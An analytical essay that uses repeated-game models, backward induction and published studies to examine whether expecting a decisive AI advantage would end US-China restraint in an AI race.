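# Whether belief in a decisive AI advantage really creates a last period

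## Restraint, repeated dealings and the idea of a last period

Rival governments sometimes hold back from moves that would help them and hurt the other side, such as racing to build a new weapon or sabotaging the other's laboratories, even though no court or police force makes them. One explanation from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is that the two governments expect to go on dealing with each other. A government that takes advantage of its rival today can expect the rival to retaliate later, and the harm may outweigh what it gained. "Restraint" below means holding back from such a move on the expectation that the rival does the same.

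Advanced AI has put this explanation in doubt. If one country could use AI to win a permanent lead over all others, it would no longer have to fear retaliation. Its dealings with its rival would have a last period, a round after which nobody can reward or punish present conduct, and a government that expected such a round might see no reason to hold back before it. The worry mostly concerns the United States and China, and two kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most or all of the economic and military work that human thinking does, roughly as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the American think tank RAND define it in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

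### The dilemma, once and many times

Most discussions of restraint start from the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles in 1950 at RAND, which was studying game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners. In the version here, two governments each choose between holding back and racing, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The first number in each cell is one's own payoff, and the second is the rival's.

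| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Own side races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, racing brings 5 and holding back brings 3. If the rival races, racing brings 1 and holding back brings 0. Racing is better either way, so two governments that each reason correctly end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 3. In a single round, only the order of these payoffs matters. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition that steady mutual restraint must beat taking turns at exploiting each other, as Axelrod (2000) explains in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*. The condition holds here, since mutual restraint brings each government 3 a round and taking turns would average 2.5.

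The sizes of the payoffs also matter when real governments choose. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that cooperation is more likely when exploiting the other side gains little and being exploited does little harm. People who fear a last period think AI makes the gain from exploiting the other side (the 5) enormous and the result of being exploited (the 0) ruinous.

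Researchers disagree about whether an AI race has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. Restraint is harder to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma, so that is the better case for examining how AI might undermine it.

If the same two governments meet round after round and each remembers what the other did, they can base their current moves on past ones. Under tit for tat, a player holds back in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. Under grim trigger, a player holds back until the rival races once, and then races in every round after that.

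Against a rival playing grim trigger, a government that races this round gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. The first of these losses cancels the gain, and the second leaves the government worse off than if it had shown restraint, unless it cares much less about later rounds than about this one. A player's continuation value is the total payoff it expects from all future rounds, discounted to the present. Restraint can last as long as cheating would reduce a player's continuation value by more than the player would gain in the current round.

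Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Racing in every round is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its plan alone. Punishment also depends on detection, and Abraham and colleagues stress that governments need some way to tell when a rival is accelerating. Mistakes also undermine restraint. Grim trigger, the harshest threat available, finished 52nd of 62 entries in the second of Axelrod's computer tournaments, partly because it never forgave a rival that was only experimenting. Governments could do just as badly if their intelligence services misread each other's data centres.

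### How a known last round undoes restraint

Suppose the two governments know that they will meet exactly ten times. In round ten there are no later rounds to consider, so they face the one-round dilemma and both race. In round nine each knows that the other will race in round ten whatever happens now, so it cannot be rewarded for restraint or punished further for racing, and both race again. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Each side ends with 10 points when it could have had 30. The result would be the same with a thousand rounds, because the reasoning starts from the last one. Theorists call this reasoning backward induction and the collapse it predicts unravelling.

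The logic is valid, but it rests on strong assumptions about the players. Each must know the number of rounds, reason perfectly, know that the other does, know that the other knows this, and so on. Each must also stay confident in the other's reasoning after watching the other hold back many times, which perfect reasoners would never have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a slight suspicion that the rival might not always race can make it rational to hold back for much of the game. In experiments, people mostly hold back until near the end of long games.

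The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1983 that the players don't need to know exactly which round is last, because if both know some upper limit on the number of rounds, they can start the induction there. This matters for AI because forecasters are more willing to say "by the end of the century" than to name a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the players would still have to work out the particular round at which the future becomes too unlikely to be worth protecting, and each would have to believe that the other had worked out the same one, so a vague conviction that things must end some day is not enough.

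### From world domination to national strategy

In the case of AI, the supposed last round comes from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines it as a lead in technology and other assets large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". He applied the idea beyond states, asking whether the first project to build a superintelligence, or the machine itself, could form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

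In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale traces the idea back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and that the cycle could leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers on AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought this might take days or even hours. If so, a project with a week's lead could be decades ahead in technology by the end of the month.

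Speed was already the point of dispute in the online discussion of Bostrom's chapter that Katja Grace opened with *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One participant suggested that the United States had come close to a decisive advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that very fast changes in capability could bring such an advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such changes.

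The idea reached a wider policy audience in 2024. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, credits this to two essays, one by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner and one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Neither used Bostrom's term. Aschenbrenner wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage" and Amodei of "robust military superiority". In the same year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). President Trump has expressed the same idea in the line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and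 Dung, 2026).

Bostrom's leader could be a single project that surprises the rest of the world, but in the strategists' later version the loser is a nuclear-armed state that has been watching the race for years. Such a state has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. pimpale concludes that no advantage over it is decisive unless the leader can destroy those weapons, stop anyone from ordering their use, or make their use bearable or irrelevant to itself. A government can be far richer and better armed than its rival without meeting Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage.

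### The argument, and three meanings of "last period"

In its strongest form, the case against restraint starts from the premise that repeated dealings discipline a government only because its rival can punish it later. A decisive advantage takes that power away from the rival. In the round when the advantage comes within reach, neither side fears later punishment, so both race. Both can foresee this, so neither can trust the other in the round before, and by the same reasoning restraint fails in every earlier round, back to the present. Neither government has to want to rule the world. It is enough that each fears the other might, because a government that holds back alone and is wrong about its rival never gets a chance to correct the mistake.

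Some of the formal work supports this view. Abraham and colleagues reject the ordinary repeated game as a model because, they write, "Once AGI is developed, the game ends." *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-round dilemma between the United States and China, then adds wonder weapons, repetition and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition sharpens the competition, even repetition, which makes restraint possible in the ordinary dilemma. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, extends the reasoning to nuclear weapons, concluding that in a strict winner-takes-all race, mutually assured destruction "is no longer a deterrent".

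The phrase "last period" covers three situations that affect restraint differently: a round known to be the last, a chance in every round that dealings will end, and a permanent prize that one side can win by racing.

In the simplest kind of last period, both sides know which round is the last. The end comes on a fixed date whatever they do, as when two firms share a licence that runs out in June. Backward induction was designed for this case, but nobody has such a date for AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here. Rivals who disagree this widely have no agreed last round from which to start the induction.

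Dealings can also end by chance, with some probability in every round. If that probability is 10 per cent, the two sides can expect ten rounds, worth 30 points under mutual restraint. At 50 per cent, they can expect two rounds, worth 6. Cheating becomes more tempting as the expected number of rounds falls, but neither side ever knows that a round will be the last. Abraham and colleagues model the arrival of AGI this way.

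An ending that comes by chance can even favour restraint, if both sides dread it and their own racing makes it more likely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance. The further the firms' best system gets ahead of safety work, the more likely a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When that risk is high enough, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

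A permanent prize works differently. One side ends the ordinary dealings by winning and keeps the gain for good, so later rounds still matter. Suppose that racing now would surely bring 5 points in every later round, while mutual restraint would bring 3. A patient government then has more reason to race than an impatient one, the reverse of the usual lesson about repeated games. The incentive to race depends on how large the prize is, how long it lasts and how likely racing is to win it. Uncertainty about the end date can stop backward induction from undermining restraint, but it does little to reduce this incentive, which doesn't depend on a known date.

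In much of the talk about a last period, the breakdown of restraint seems inevitable because the end date is known. The AI scenarios behind that talk describe a prize, a decisive advantage, rather than a known date. The difference matters because a prize has to be shown to exist, and to be within reach, before it can undo restraint.

### Six beliefs the argument needs

Governments act on what their leaders believe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note that states in their model of a pause on superintelligence act on the payoffs they perceive. Mateusz splits the case for an American race into four claims: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could get there soon enough, and that racing is still its best option after rivals react. Those claims bear on whether one country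 should race. For restraint between two countries to collapse, leaders must hold the six beliefs below, which the following sections test. Leaders don't have to be certain of any of these, since even a modest chance of a very large prize can tempt them.

1. **A threshold exists.** Some level of AI hands its owner a decisive advantage, where otherwise each improvement would bring only a somewhat stronger position. Roussel and colleagues measure the winner's advantage on a scale from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes all. The argument needs a value close to 1.

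2. **The threshold is near.** If it lies forty years off, a government that breaks faith today still has forty years of retaliation to live through.

3. **Crossing it yields lasting control.** A lead that fades gives the loser back its power to punish. pimpale proposes a demanding test: the winner must be able, and politically willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own.

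4. **The rival could neither retaliate nor catch up.** Rendall and colleagues report two doubts. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

5. **Holding back lowers one's own chance of crossing first.** Abraham and colleagues build this into their model, where a country that goes slowly against a fast rival has less than an even chance of winning. They also name a way in which it could fail: haste might cause small accidents, and a public backlash might then stall the programme.

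6. **The rival reasons the same way.** A rival that doubts any of the other five still has its ordinary reasons for restraint. A government that knows this can hold back without expecting betrayal. But if it wrongly thinks that its rival is racing for the prize, it may start the race that it fears.

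## How a permanent win changes the incentive to hold back

The payoffs in the earlier table and a discount factor are enough to calculate how large a permanent prize must be, and how likely racing must be to win it, before restraint fails. The payoffs are 3 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 5 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. The discount factor, d, is the value now of a point that arrives next round. Here d is 0.9, so a point ten rounds away is worth about a third of a point now.

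### From an ordinary ending to a permanent prize

Suppose first that dealings never end and that both governments play grim trigger. A steady stream of points is worth its size divided by 1 − d, so restraint is worth 3/0.1, or 30. A government that breaks it collects 5 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 14. Multiplying both totals by 1 − d turns them into averages per round, which are easier to compare. Restraint holds as long as

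3 ≥ (1 − d) × 5 + d × 1,

which means that d must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A government could value the next round at only half of this one and still hold back.

If dealings may also end after each round with probability h, whatever either government does, future rounds are worth less because they may never happen, so d(1 − h) replaces d. Holding back is still worthwhile until h reaches about 0.44, at which point the two governments expect to meet only a little more than twice.

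A prize that racing can win does far more damage. Suppose that a government that breaks restraint has a chance q of winning w points in every later round, for good. If the attempt fails, the rival races too and both get 1 from then on. Restraint now needs

3 ≥ (1 − d) × 5 + d × [qw + (1 − q) × 1].

| Prize per round (w) | Highest q at which restraint survives, d = 0.9 | The same limit as d approaches 1 |
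|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.020 |

If the prize is 5, which only makes the lone racer's usual gain permanent, governments keep holding back unless an attempt to win it would succeed nearly half the time. A government will race for a prize of 100, about 33 times what restraint yields, even if its chance of winning is only one in fifty.

The size of the prize matters only because racing helps to win it. Suppose that each round brings a 10 per cent chance that somebody's research delivers the 100-point prize, and that a coin toss then decides which government gets it, however either has behaved. Dealings can still end and the prize is just as large, but a government that holds back is as likely to win as one that races. The prize therefore adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancels out. That leaves d(1 − h), which is 0.81 here,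 well above 0.5, so restraint holds. The chance of an ending does little by itself to undermine restraint. The damage comes from the extra chance of winning that a government gets by racing, multiplied by the difference between winning and not winning.

### Patience has a limit

Making players care more about the future, the usual advice for repeated games, helps only up to a point when the prize is permanent. As d approaches 1, the one-round gain from racing stops mattering, and the government compares a permanent stream of 3 from restraint with one averaging 1 + q(w − 1) from racing. The highest q at which restraint can last is then (3 − 1)/(w − 1), shown in the last column of the table. If q is higher, restraint fails however patient the government is.

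Patience can even work against restraint if racing lowers a government's payoff at first, because a patient government is more willing to accept an early loss for a later prize. If the rival notices at once, the racer gets 1 in the first round instead of 5. For a prize of 10, the highest q at which restraint holds is then 0.44 when d is 0.5, 0.25 when d is 0.9, and 0.22 as d approaches 1.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, found the same pattern in a model of war. The two sides in it understand each other perfectly and would both do better in the short run by settling. But a settlement only divides what is available today, and a side that accepts it gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. If doing better today also means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of fighting compound. They concluded that war is therefore more likely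 the more the future matters. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a related model in a laboratory and found that conflict became more likely as the future mattered more. Laboratory stakes are a poor guide to what governments would do, but the result shows that the effect isn't limited to perfectly rational players.

### When racing is a lottery

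The calculation so far oddly assumes that a lone racer may win the prize but that nobody ever wins if both sides race. A more natural assumption is that one of the two will win, with each side equally likely to do so. The winner then gets w points a round for good, while the loser gets l points a round.

The lottery is worth (w + l)/2 a round on average. If the winner gets 10 and the loser 0, that is 5, compared with 3 from restraint. Both governments would then rather race than hold back, so they no longer face a dilemma. Neither would want a treaty, because each would expect to do worse under it. This happens whenever w + l is more than 6, provided that the governments care only about their average payoff.

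The dilemma returns if losing is bad enough. With a prize of 10, mutual restraint is again better than the lottery once the loser gets less than −4 a round, which might represent conquest or the fall of the regime. With a prize of 100, the loser's payoff would have to fall below −94. Grim trigger requires a slightly lower payoff, because the race must be enough worse than restraint to outweigh the immediate gain from cheating. At d = 0.9 and a prize of 10, the loser's payoff has to be below about −4.4, even if a surprise dash has no chance of winning outright.

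Losing can be so bad that the game changes character. Let the winner get 10 and the loser −20, and give a surprise dash a 30 per cent chance of winning outright, with the even lottery to follow if it fails. The average payoffs per round to one's own side are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side holds back** | 3 | −8.6 |
| **Own side races** | about 0 | −4.4 |

Racing is now the better choice only if the rival also races, so each government's decision depends on how far it trusts the other to hold back. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it is at least 58 per cent sure that its rival will. Making defeat worse lowers this threshold, to 43 per cent when the loser gets −40, because a failed dash then leads to a gamble in which losing is worse. The threshold never falls below 30 per cent, the chance that a surprise dash succeeds.

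### Trust and the fear of losing control

Katzke and Futerman mean this structure when they call the race a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own premise that superintelligence can defeat a nuclear-armed state. If so, they argue, a rival has grounds to attack the project before it is finished, a loss of control would threaten the country that built the system, and whoever commands it could overthrow their own government. A country that wins the race may therefore end up worse off than if no country had raced.

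In their illustration, each side gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from mutual racing and 0 from being left behind. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps the 2 and the 0, but only this order fits their text.) With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees even a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They therefore think that verification (ways of checking that the other side is keeping to an agreement) could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

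In another of their examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. It therefore builds the system, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. In the first example, a country that races alone loses most of what it had, whereas here it runs a 10 per cent risk of losing control. The trust dilemma depends on leaders believing something closer to the first. If they thought that a lone winner could manage the dangers, the payoff from racing alone might exceed 10, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

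Roussel and colleagues quantify this comparison in their model of a moratorium. Two states each choose once whether to race or to pause. A pause is completely safe, but if the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone. They based that figure partly on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome this bad. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes all, a safe defeat is worth 0. Catastrophe has a payoff of −C, so when C is zero it is no worse than defeat.

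Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and small differences in capability matter a lot. Racing against a state that pauses then raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. In the model, both states race if C, which measures their fear of catastrophe, is below about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. If a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the lower threshold drops from 1.6 to 0.8, so narrowing the gap between winning and losing safely encourages restraint as much as a large increase in the fear of catastrophe. Greater uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

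If C is 2 and one state has a lead that would let it win 88 per cent of the time when both act alike, the leader pauses and the follower races, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion. Pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning to 62 per cent, but the leader accepts this because its own win would then be safe, leaving a danger only if the follower wins. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to about 6.

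The states in the moratorium model pause because they fear what they might build. They decide once and nobody can retaliate, so their restraint doesn't depend on repeated dealings and a last period wouldn't remove it. This restraint is vulnerable because it depends on C, which is how much worse a government considers catastrophe than defeat. A government that sees little difference between the two has a C close to zero and will race unless the prize is small.

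### A race in which AGI could arrive in any round

Abraham and colleagues model both the prize and repeated dealings, starting with a single choice. The country that gets AGI first receives A, the other receives B, and if either accelerates, both bear a cost c for the danger. A country that goes slowly against a fast rival has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. Accelerating against a slow rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff, before subtracting c, by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is more than c. If it is less, the countries face a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is as stable as mutual racing and better for both.

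Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. Accelerating against a slow rival gains 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is 1 but not if it is 2. As in the coin-toss example, the prize adds to the incentive to accelerate only to the extent that speed raises the chance of winning it.

In the longer version, the countries choose again in every round. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and until it does, both countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress. Under grim trigger, each must weigh one round of better odds of coming first against the returns it would lose in every later round of mutual racing. We can use the payoffs from the original table as those returns, give a lone racer a 75 per cent chance of coming first if AGI arrives, and leave out the shared danger. The condition that Abraham and colleagues derive then gives the following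 limits.

| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Largest gap between first and second place (A − B) that restraint survives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 576 |
| 20% | 96 |
| 40% | 6 |
| 50% | 0 |

The gap is a one-off sum of points, so a gap of 576 equals the points from 192 rounds of mutual restraint. The limit is this high because cheating gains so little. A side that cheats has better odds for only one round, until its rival responds, and AGI has only a 10 per cent chance of arriving in that round. Cheating therefore raises that side's chance of winning by two and a half percentage points.

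That small figure rests on the assumptions that racing affects who gets AGI but never how soon it comes, and that a head start disappears as soon as the rival speeds up. In real research, a country that races undetected for six months may keep the head start it gained. If it does, cheating adds much more to its chance of winning, and the limits in the table are too high. The ability to respond matters just as much, because nobody can punish a cheat if each country has to choose its speed once and keep to it. With a 10 per cent chance of arrival, the loss from the shared danger would then have to exceed 18 points plus a quarter of the gap for restraint to be stable.

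Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI arriving constant, but they note that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. The table also suggests that restraint that was safe at a 10 per cent chance could fail at 40 per cent. If both governments could see that stage coming, unravelling might start from there, although they would have to agree on roughly when that stage would begin.

Root has a different starting point and reaches a more pessimistic result. In his one-round game, the two countries sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. He finds that repetition makes matters worse, which fits the pattern in Garfinkel and Skaperdas, where a longer future raises the value of an early advantage. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of the technology,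 or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

### Racing with no prize at all

So far, the reason to race has been the prize. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model competition between firms with no such prize. A firm that pulls ahead earns more and its rival earns less, but the rival stays in business and neither firm wins for good. The only permanent event is a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

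In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm advances at a steady speed until it decides to stop, after which it can't start again. The danger comes from pushing the best technology further, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, there is a level of technology that neither will pass. At that level, a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. The proof uses backward induction, which rules out restraint in the ten-round dilemma but here shows that the race must end.

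The guarantee weakens when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls behind, and the danger continues, until its rival finds out. In one illustration, with time measured in years, disaster comes after one year on average. Racing until disaster is worth about 1.2 times a firm's current yearly profit, and a joint stop is worth about 10 times. Racing for ever can then sustain itself only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, because even a small chance of reaching the much better safe outcome is worth taking. With a safer technology or a less patient firm, the news would have to travel faster to rule out endless racing. Even when it travels fast enough, each firm would like the other to stop first, so they may overshoot the safe level while they wait.

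Distrust does more harm than delay. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. In the same illustration, with news taking two years on average, the results depend on how likely a firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- Below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational.
- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms may all stop at once or may all race for ever.
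- Above about 17 per cent, endless racing between two rational firms becomes less and less likely. At 50 per cent, the chance is at most about 4 per cent.

Partial transparency between two suspicious rivals may be worse than less transparency. At a trust level of about 8 per cent, rational firms can agree to stop together as long as news of whether the other has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. If it arrives sooner, each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other really stopped, so neither stops. Cooperation returns only when the average delay is below about seven months, because it is then worthwhile to stop first and rely on a quick response.

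These thresholds look low because the disaster in the illustration is so close. The result also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If existing technology still threatens them both afterward, a higher background risk prolongs the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh allow the firms to slow down, pause and start again, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. "Pacing" means keeping the best system level with safety research. Whether racing or pacing is stable depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of that research. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and a firm's own progress affects its profits twice as strongly as its rival's does. If the rate of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Above 1, the reverse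 is true. Between 0.5 and 1, both are possible, and the firms can be stuck in a race even though both would earn more by pacing.

One firm slowing down on its own doesn't end the race. In one example from this middle region, a firm with a small lead would earn 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by pacing for a while against a rival that never slows down. That small loss is enough to keep the race going. The threat in grim trigger can sustain pacing, and over a wide range of conditions it does so exactly when both firms prefer lasting pacing to lasting racing.

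Pacing works less well if firms can hide what they have built. If rivals see a new system only when its owner deploys it, a firm can race in secret and keep the lead it gains before the other responds. Abraham and colleagues leave out this possibility. In the case above, with a constant disaster rate of 0.75, Fudenberg and Koh's formula shows that pacing can survive a delay of up to about 0.27 time units, a fifth of the average time to disaster. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay. If the danger is high enough, pacing survives any delay, because racing ahead isn't worthwhile even in secret.

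A government should care about the people a disaster would kill as well as its own lost income, which makes pacing easier to sustain than it is for these firms. But a government can also attack its rival and may fear conquest, which make pacing harder and aren't included in these models. A permanent prize would give each side another reason to race. But the firms race under some conditions even without such a prize, so seeing two countries race doesn't show that either expects a last period.

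## What happens when nobody knows the end date

Restraint unravels from a last round only if its date is common knowledge, meaning that both governments know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied cases where this condition fails and found that a little doubt can make restraint possible again.

### How little doubt is enough

In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012) created uncertainty about the end date by telling one player the true number of rounds and the other a number five rounds too low. Neither knew whose number was true. A player told 20 knows the game will end by round 25. But the rival may have been told 25 and think 30 rounds are possible, and such a rival must also allow for an opponent who thinks 35 are possible. Both players know the game will end,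 but there is no upper limit they can agree on, so they have no last round from which to start the backward induction. Racing throughout is still an equilibrium, but so is holding back until the second-last round, and many players in the experiment did cooperate.

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, showed that restraint for almost the whole game can be an equilibrium even when the players have very little doubt about its length. They always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin, which was a single round in an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, and they nearly always know it exactly. Each also knows that the other knows, and knows that the other knows this, through a number of layers that grows with the length of the game. If the game has 1,000 rounds and the chance of not knowing the exact number is 1 per cent, there are ten such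 layers. Restraint is still possible because common knowledge requires every layer, and the players lack the later ones.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi 2024) is closer to the case of two governments with secret forecasts of when AI will end their ordinary dealings. Each player privately knows a deadline, and the game ends at the earlier of the two. Suppose a government knows that at most two rounds are left and that its rival's deadline is probably later. A rival with a later deadline still expects to deal with the government next round, and will hold back then if it sees restraint now. The government therefore holds back in the second-to-last round and races only in the last. When the deadlines are independent, ordinary threats work as well as they would if neither player knew anything about the date.

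Restraint is harder to sustain when the two players probably share a deadline. If holding back lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its rival's by 2, simple threats stop working once the chance of a shared deadline reaches one in three. Salmi proved that a more complicated plan, in which players start to race at random as their deadlines approach, can preserve cooperation for most of a long game whenever that chance is below 100 per cent. If both deadlines are public, restraint collapses. By the same logic, a joint public forecast that named the year of AGI could weaken restraint more than two secret forecasts that happened to agree.

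All these results show that restraint is possible, not that it will happen.

### Doubt about the rival

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) reached a stronger result by adding a different doubt. Both players in its model know which round is last, but one thinks there is a small chance, p, that its rival is committed to tit for tat. A rival with no such commitment can pretend to have one. If it races right after the other player has held back, it reveals that it was pretending, and both sides race from then on. Early in a long game, it keeps pretending because many rounds of mutual restraint are worth more to it than one round of exploitation.

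With the payoffs of the original dilemma and no discounting, their proof gives a limit of 6/p + 3 rounds. Neither side races while more rounds than that remain, except in equilibria where some other equilibrium would be better for one side and no worse for the other.

| Chance that the rival is committed to tit for tat | Rounds before the end in which restraint may fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 |
| 10% | 63 |
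| 5% | 123 |
| 1% | 603 |

The limit depends on the doubt and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival plays tit for tat, a game of 1,000 rounds would have at least 937 rounds of mutual restraint. Kreps and colleagues point out that the true number of rounds at risk may be much smaller than the limit. For instance, a government facing a rival certain to play tit for tat should race only in the last round, but the formula gives a limit of nine.

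How much this protects restraint before AGI depends on how long a round lasts. Sixty-three rounds take just over five years if governments need a month to notice and answer each other's moves, and nearly sixteen years if they need three months. If both sides expect the threshold within a few years, the proof therefore guarantees little, although restraint might still last.

The doubt can also be about what the other side knows. Suppose the American government is certain that the Chinese government is not committed to tit for tat, but the Chinese government is not quite sure that the Americans know this. The Chinese government then has a reason to keep pretending that it is committed, and the American government gains by acting as if it believed the pretence. Kreps and colleagues show that the same thing happens with further layers of doubt.

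Doubt about a rival's payoffs helps less than doubt about the end date. If each government sees a small chance that the other would rather hold back as long as its rival does, as in a trust dilemma, then restraint until the last few rounds is one equilibrium among several. If only one government has this doubt, both race from the start. Doubt can also do harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep racing because each suspects that the other will never stop.

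### When the last round can end in more than one way

In the ordinary dilemma, a known last round undoes restraint only because that round has only one equilibrium, in which both sides race. Suppose the two governments can also choose open sabotage. If both do, each gets −2. If only one does, it gets 0 and its rival gets −3. The last round now has two equilibria, mutual racing at 1 each and mutual sabotage at −2 each.

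In a two-round game, the governments can now plan to hold back in the first round and race in the second. If either cheats in the first round, both switch to sabotage in the second. Cheating gains 2 in the first round but loses 3 in the second, so both hold back in the first. The threat is believable because if one side sabotages, the other's best response is to do the same.

In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved that, under weak conditions, a long enough game with a known end can produce, on average, almost any result that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself. Smith (1995) worked out exactly which games qualify in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*. The plain prisoner's dilemma does not qualify because it has only one equilibrium. A trust dilemma needs no threat, because each side would willingly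 hold back even in the last round if it trusted the other to do the same.

The threat of sabotage works only if both sides can still hurt each other in the last round, so Benoit and Krishna's result does not help when one side has a decisive advantage.

### A threshold that people may recognise only afterwards

If the date of an AI threshold is uncertain, the chance that it arrives in a given round can rise or fall over time. Suppose both governments are certain that the threshold will come within ten rounds and think each round equally likely. The chance is 10 per cent in the first round and, if the threshold has not yet arrived, 50 per cent in the ninth and 100 per cent in the tenth. This gives both governments a shared upper limit, and restraint can unravel backward from it.

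Suppose governments think AI progress is equally likely to be fast, with a 30 per cent chance of reaching a threshold in each round, or slow, with a 2 per cent chance. The chance in the first round is then 16 per cent. If five rounds pass without a threshold, slow progress looks much more likely, and the chance in the next round falls to about 6 per cent. After ten rounds without one, it is about 3 per cent. These governments have more reason to hold back the longer they wait, unless they see AI progress speeding up.

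Players can also easily recognise the last round of a laboratory game, whereas leaders may disagree for years about whether an AI system has changed the balance of power. A leading government that has crossed the threshold without realising it still fears retaliation, and its rival still believes it can retaliate. Restraint can therefore outlast the conditions that made it rational. It can also break down years early if leaders wrongly believe the threshold has been crossed.

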